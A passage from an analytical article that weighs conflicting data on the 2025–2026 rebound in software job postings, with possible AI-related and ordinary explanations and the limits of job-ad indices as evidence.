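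The two sources cover different employers, which may explain much of the disagreement. TrueUp covers only tech companies, in any country, while Indeed covers all US industries. Tech companies also seem to have started recovering earlier, since their openings grew in 2024, before Indeed's index reached its low. Both sources could be right if the growth has moved from tech companies to other employers, but neither breaks down its figures in a way that would confirm this.

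Rachitsky's hiring figures are the strongest reason to doubt the recovery. They come from Live Data Technologies, which tracks the job changes of 124 million professionals. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers from May 2025 to April 2026, less than half the 2022 peak of 239,000. The number had fallen every year since that peak, but Indeed's index rose about 18% over roughly the same twelve months.

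Since January 2024, open engineering roles have risen by 44% while hires have fallen by 17%. Rachitsky concludes that good engineers are getting harder to recruit, which is possible, but companies may also be slower to decide or may advertise jobs they are in no hurry to fill. The openings are also worldwide while the hires are only in the United States, so some of the new openings may be in countries where engineers cost less.

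Openings for tech recruiters have risen by nearly 300% since mid-2023. Rachitsky sees this as a hopeful sign, because companies that plan to hire engineers need recruiters first. Recruiter openings have been a poor predictor so far, because hires of engineers kept falling while those openings grew. But the hiring data end in April 2026, and more than a third of the recovery in Indeed's index came after that.

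### Why experienced developers might be in demand

The proposed explanations mostly concern how AI has changed developers' work. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026), which draws on CNBC's reporting, gives two from Sneha Puri, an economist at Indeed. The first is that businesses still need developers to supervise automated coding. An experienced developer is more likely to notice that a program works in testing but will fail with a million users, or that it exposes customers' data.

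There is more AI-written code to check. GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, reported in October 2026 that AI agents were involved in one in three pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), up from fewer than one in ten a year earlier. Existing staff may be doing the checking, so this doesn't show that companies are hiring experienced people for it. "Involved" could also include pull requests in which an agent reviewed code that a person had written.

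Puri's other explanation is that companies want people who can build AI tools into everyday work, more than people who build AI systems from scratch. A hospital might need someone to connect a language model to its patient records without breaking privacy rules. This explanation has the most direct support in the ads, because jobs with AI in the title made up 37% of the growth. In April 2026, more than 47% of software job ads mentioned AI, according to Fortune (2026).

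Some of this is probably a change of wording. An employer that wanted a software engineer in 2024 may advertise for an "AI engineer" in 2026 to do much the same work. eWeek's *AI Is Becoming a Default Job Requirement, Indeed Report Finds* notes that many ads use only broad labels such as "AI" or "GenAI" and that few name a specific tool. Some ads mention AI only because the employer uses it to screen applicants. The 37% is more reliable than the 47% because it counts only job titles, although employers also change titles to follow fashion.

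A third possibility is that **cheaper software leads companies to order more of it**, as economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics have also argued. Eric Kutcher, North America chair of the consulting firm McKinsey, told CNBC that businesses were generating more code than ever and that developers who used AI well stood to benefit. But this doesn't necessarily mean more work for developers, since AI may be writing the additional code.

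Indeed Hiring Lab's comparison of occupations gives some indirect support to the idea that better AI tools have begun to increase demand for the people who use them. Job postings fell most between May 2022 and May 2026 in the occupations most exposed to AI, but between May 2025 and May 2026 those occupations generally recovered most. This could also be because the occupations that had fallen furthest had the most ground to regain.

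The timing is also weaker evidence than Indeed Hiring Lab suggests. Claude Code and similar tools were released at about the time of the rebound, which it calls a coincidence "that cannot be ignored". But software job ads kept falling for at least two months after the release. Companies may have needed time to try the tools, but if we allow for that delay, almost any later recovery would fit the theory.

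An ordinary recovery, unrelated to AI, could explain part of the growth. Indeed Hiring Lab's *The US Tech Hiring Freeze Continues* (2025) lists overhiring during the boom as one of two main explanations for the earlier slump. After three years of cuts and little hiring, some companies would need staff again. With many developers looking for work, they could also require experience for jobs that once went to beginners. Cheaper borrowing is a less likely cause, because the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates by September 2026.

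Remote work may also contribute to graduates' difficulties. Indeed Hiring Lab cites researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who linked those difficulties more closely to remote work than to AI.

Of the three AI explanations, demand for people to integrate AI has the best evidence, and it probably accounts for some of the growth. The supervision argument better explains why employers prefer experience, but it lacks direct evidence from hiring. Cheaper software could raise demand for developers in general, but it wouldn't favor experienced ones unless AI was also doing the simpler work. The rebound is evidence against the idea that better coding tools must reduce demand for developers, because the tools improved greatly while job ads were increasing.

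### What job ads can't show

The index counts open ads, so it can rise just because employers take longer to fill jobs. Suppose employers post 100 ads a week and each stays open for four weeks, so 400 are open at any time. If filling a job starts to take five weeks, 500 will be open, a rise of 25% with no additional jobs. A slowdown of that size could account for almost the whole recovery since May 2025, and it would show up as falling hires alongside rising openings. There is no direct evidence that this happened to software ads on Indeed, but the index can't rule it out.

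Some ads don't correspond to a job that anyone will get soon. Employers leave ads up after filling a position, or collect applications for jobs they may never create. They may also advertise one job in several cities, or ten vacancies in one ad. In its report on seniority, Indeed averages daily counts so that an ad relisted under a new number isn't counted twice in the same period, but this can't show whether an employer intends to hire.

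The index also misses jobs that employers fill without advertising on Indeed. Poleg notes in *Software development job postings vs. all jobs* that it shows relative posting activity, not employment or vacancies across every hiring channel. A company may promote someone, hire a former colleague or move existing staff, as Meta did when it reassigned 7,000 people to AI work. Beginners may be undercounted more than other hires, because large companies often recruit graduates through internships and university visits. The 4.5% of software ads that are entry-level could therefore understate beginners' share of hires.
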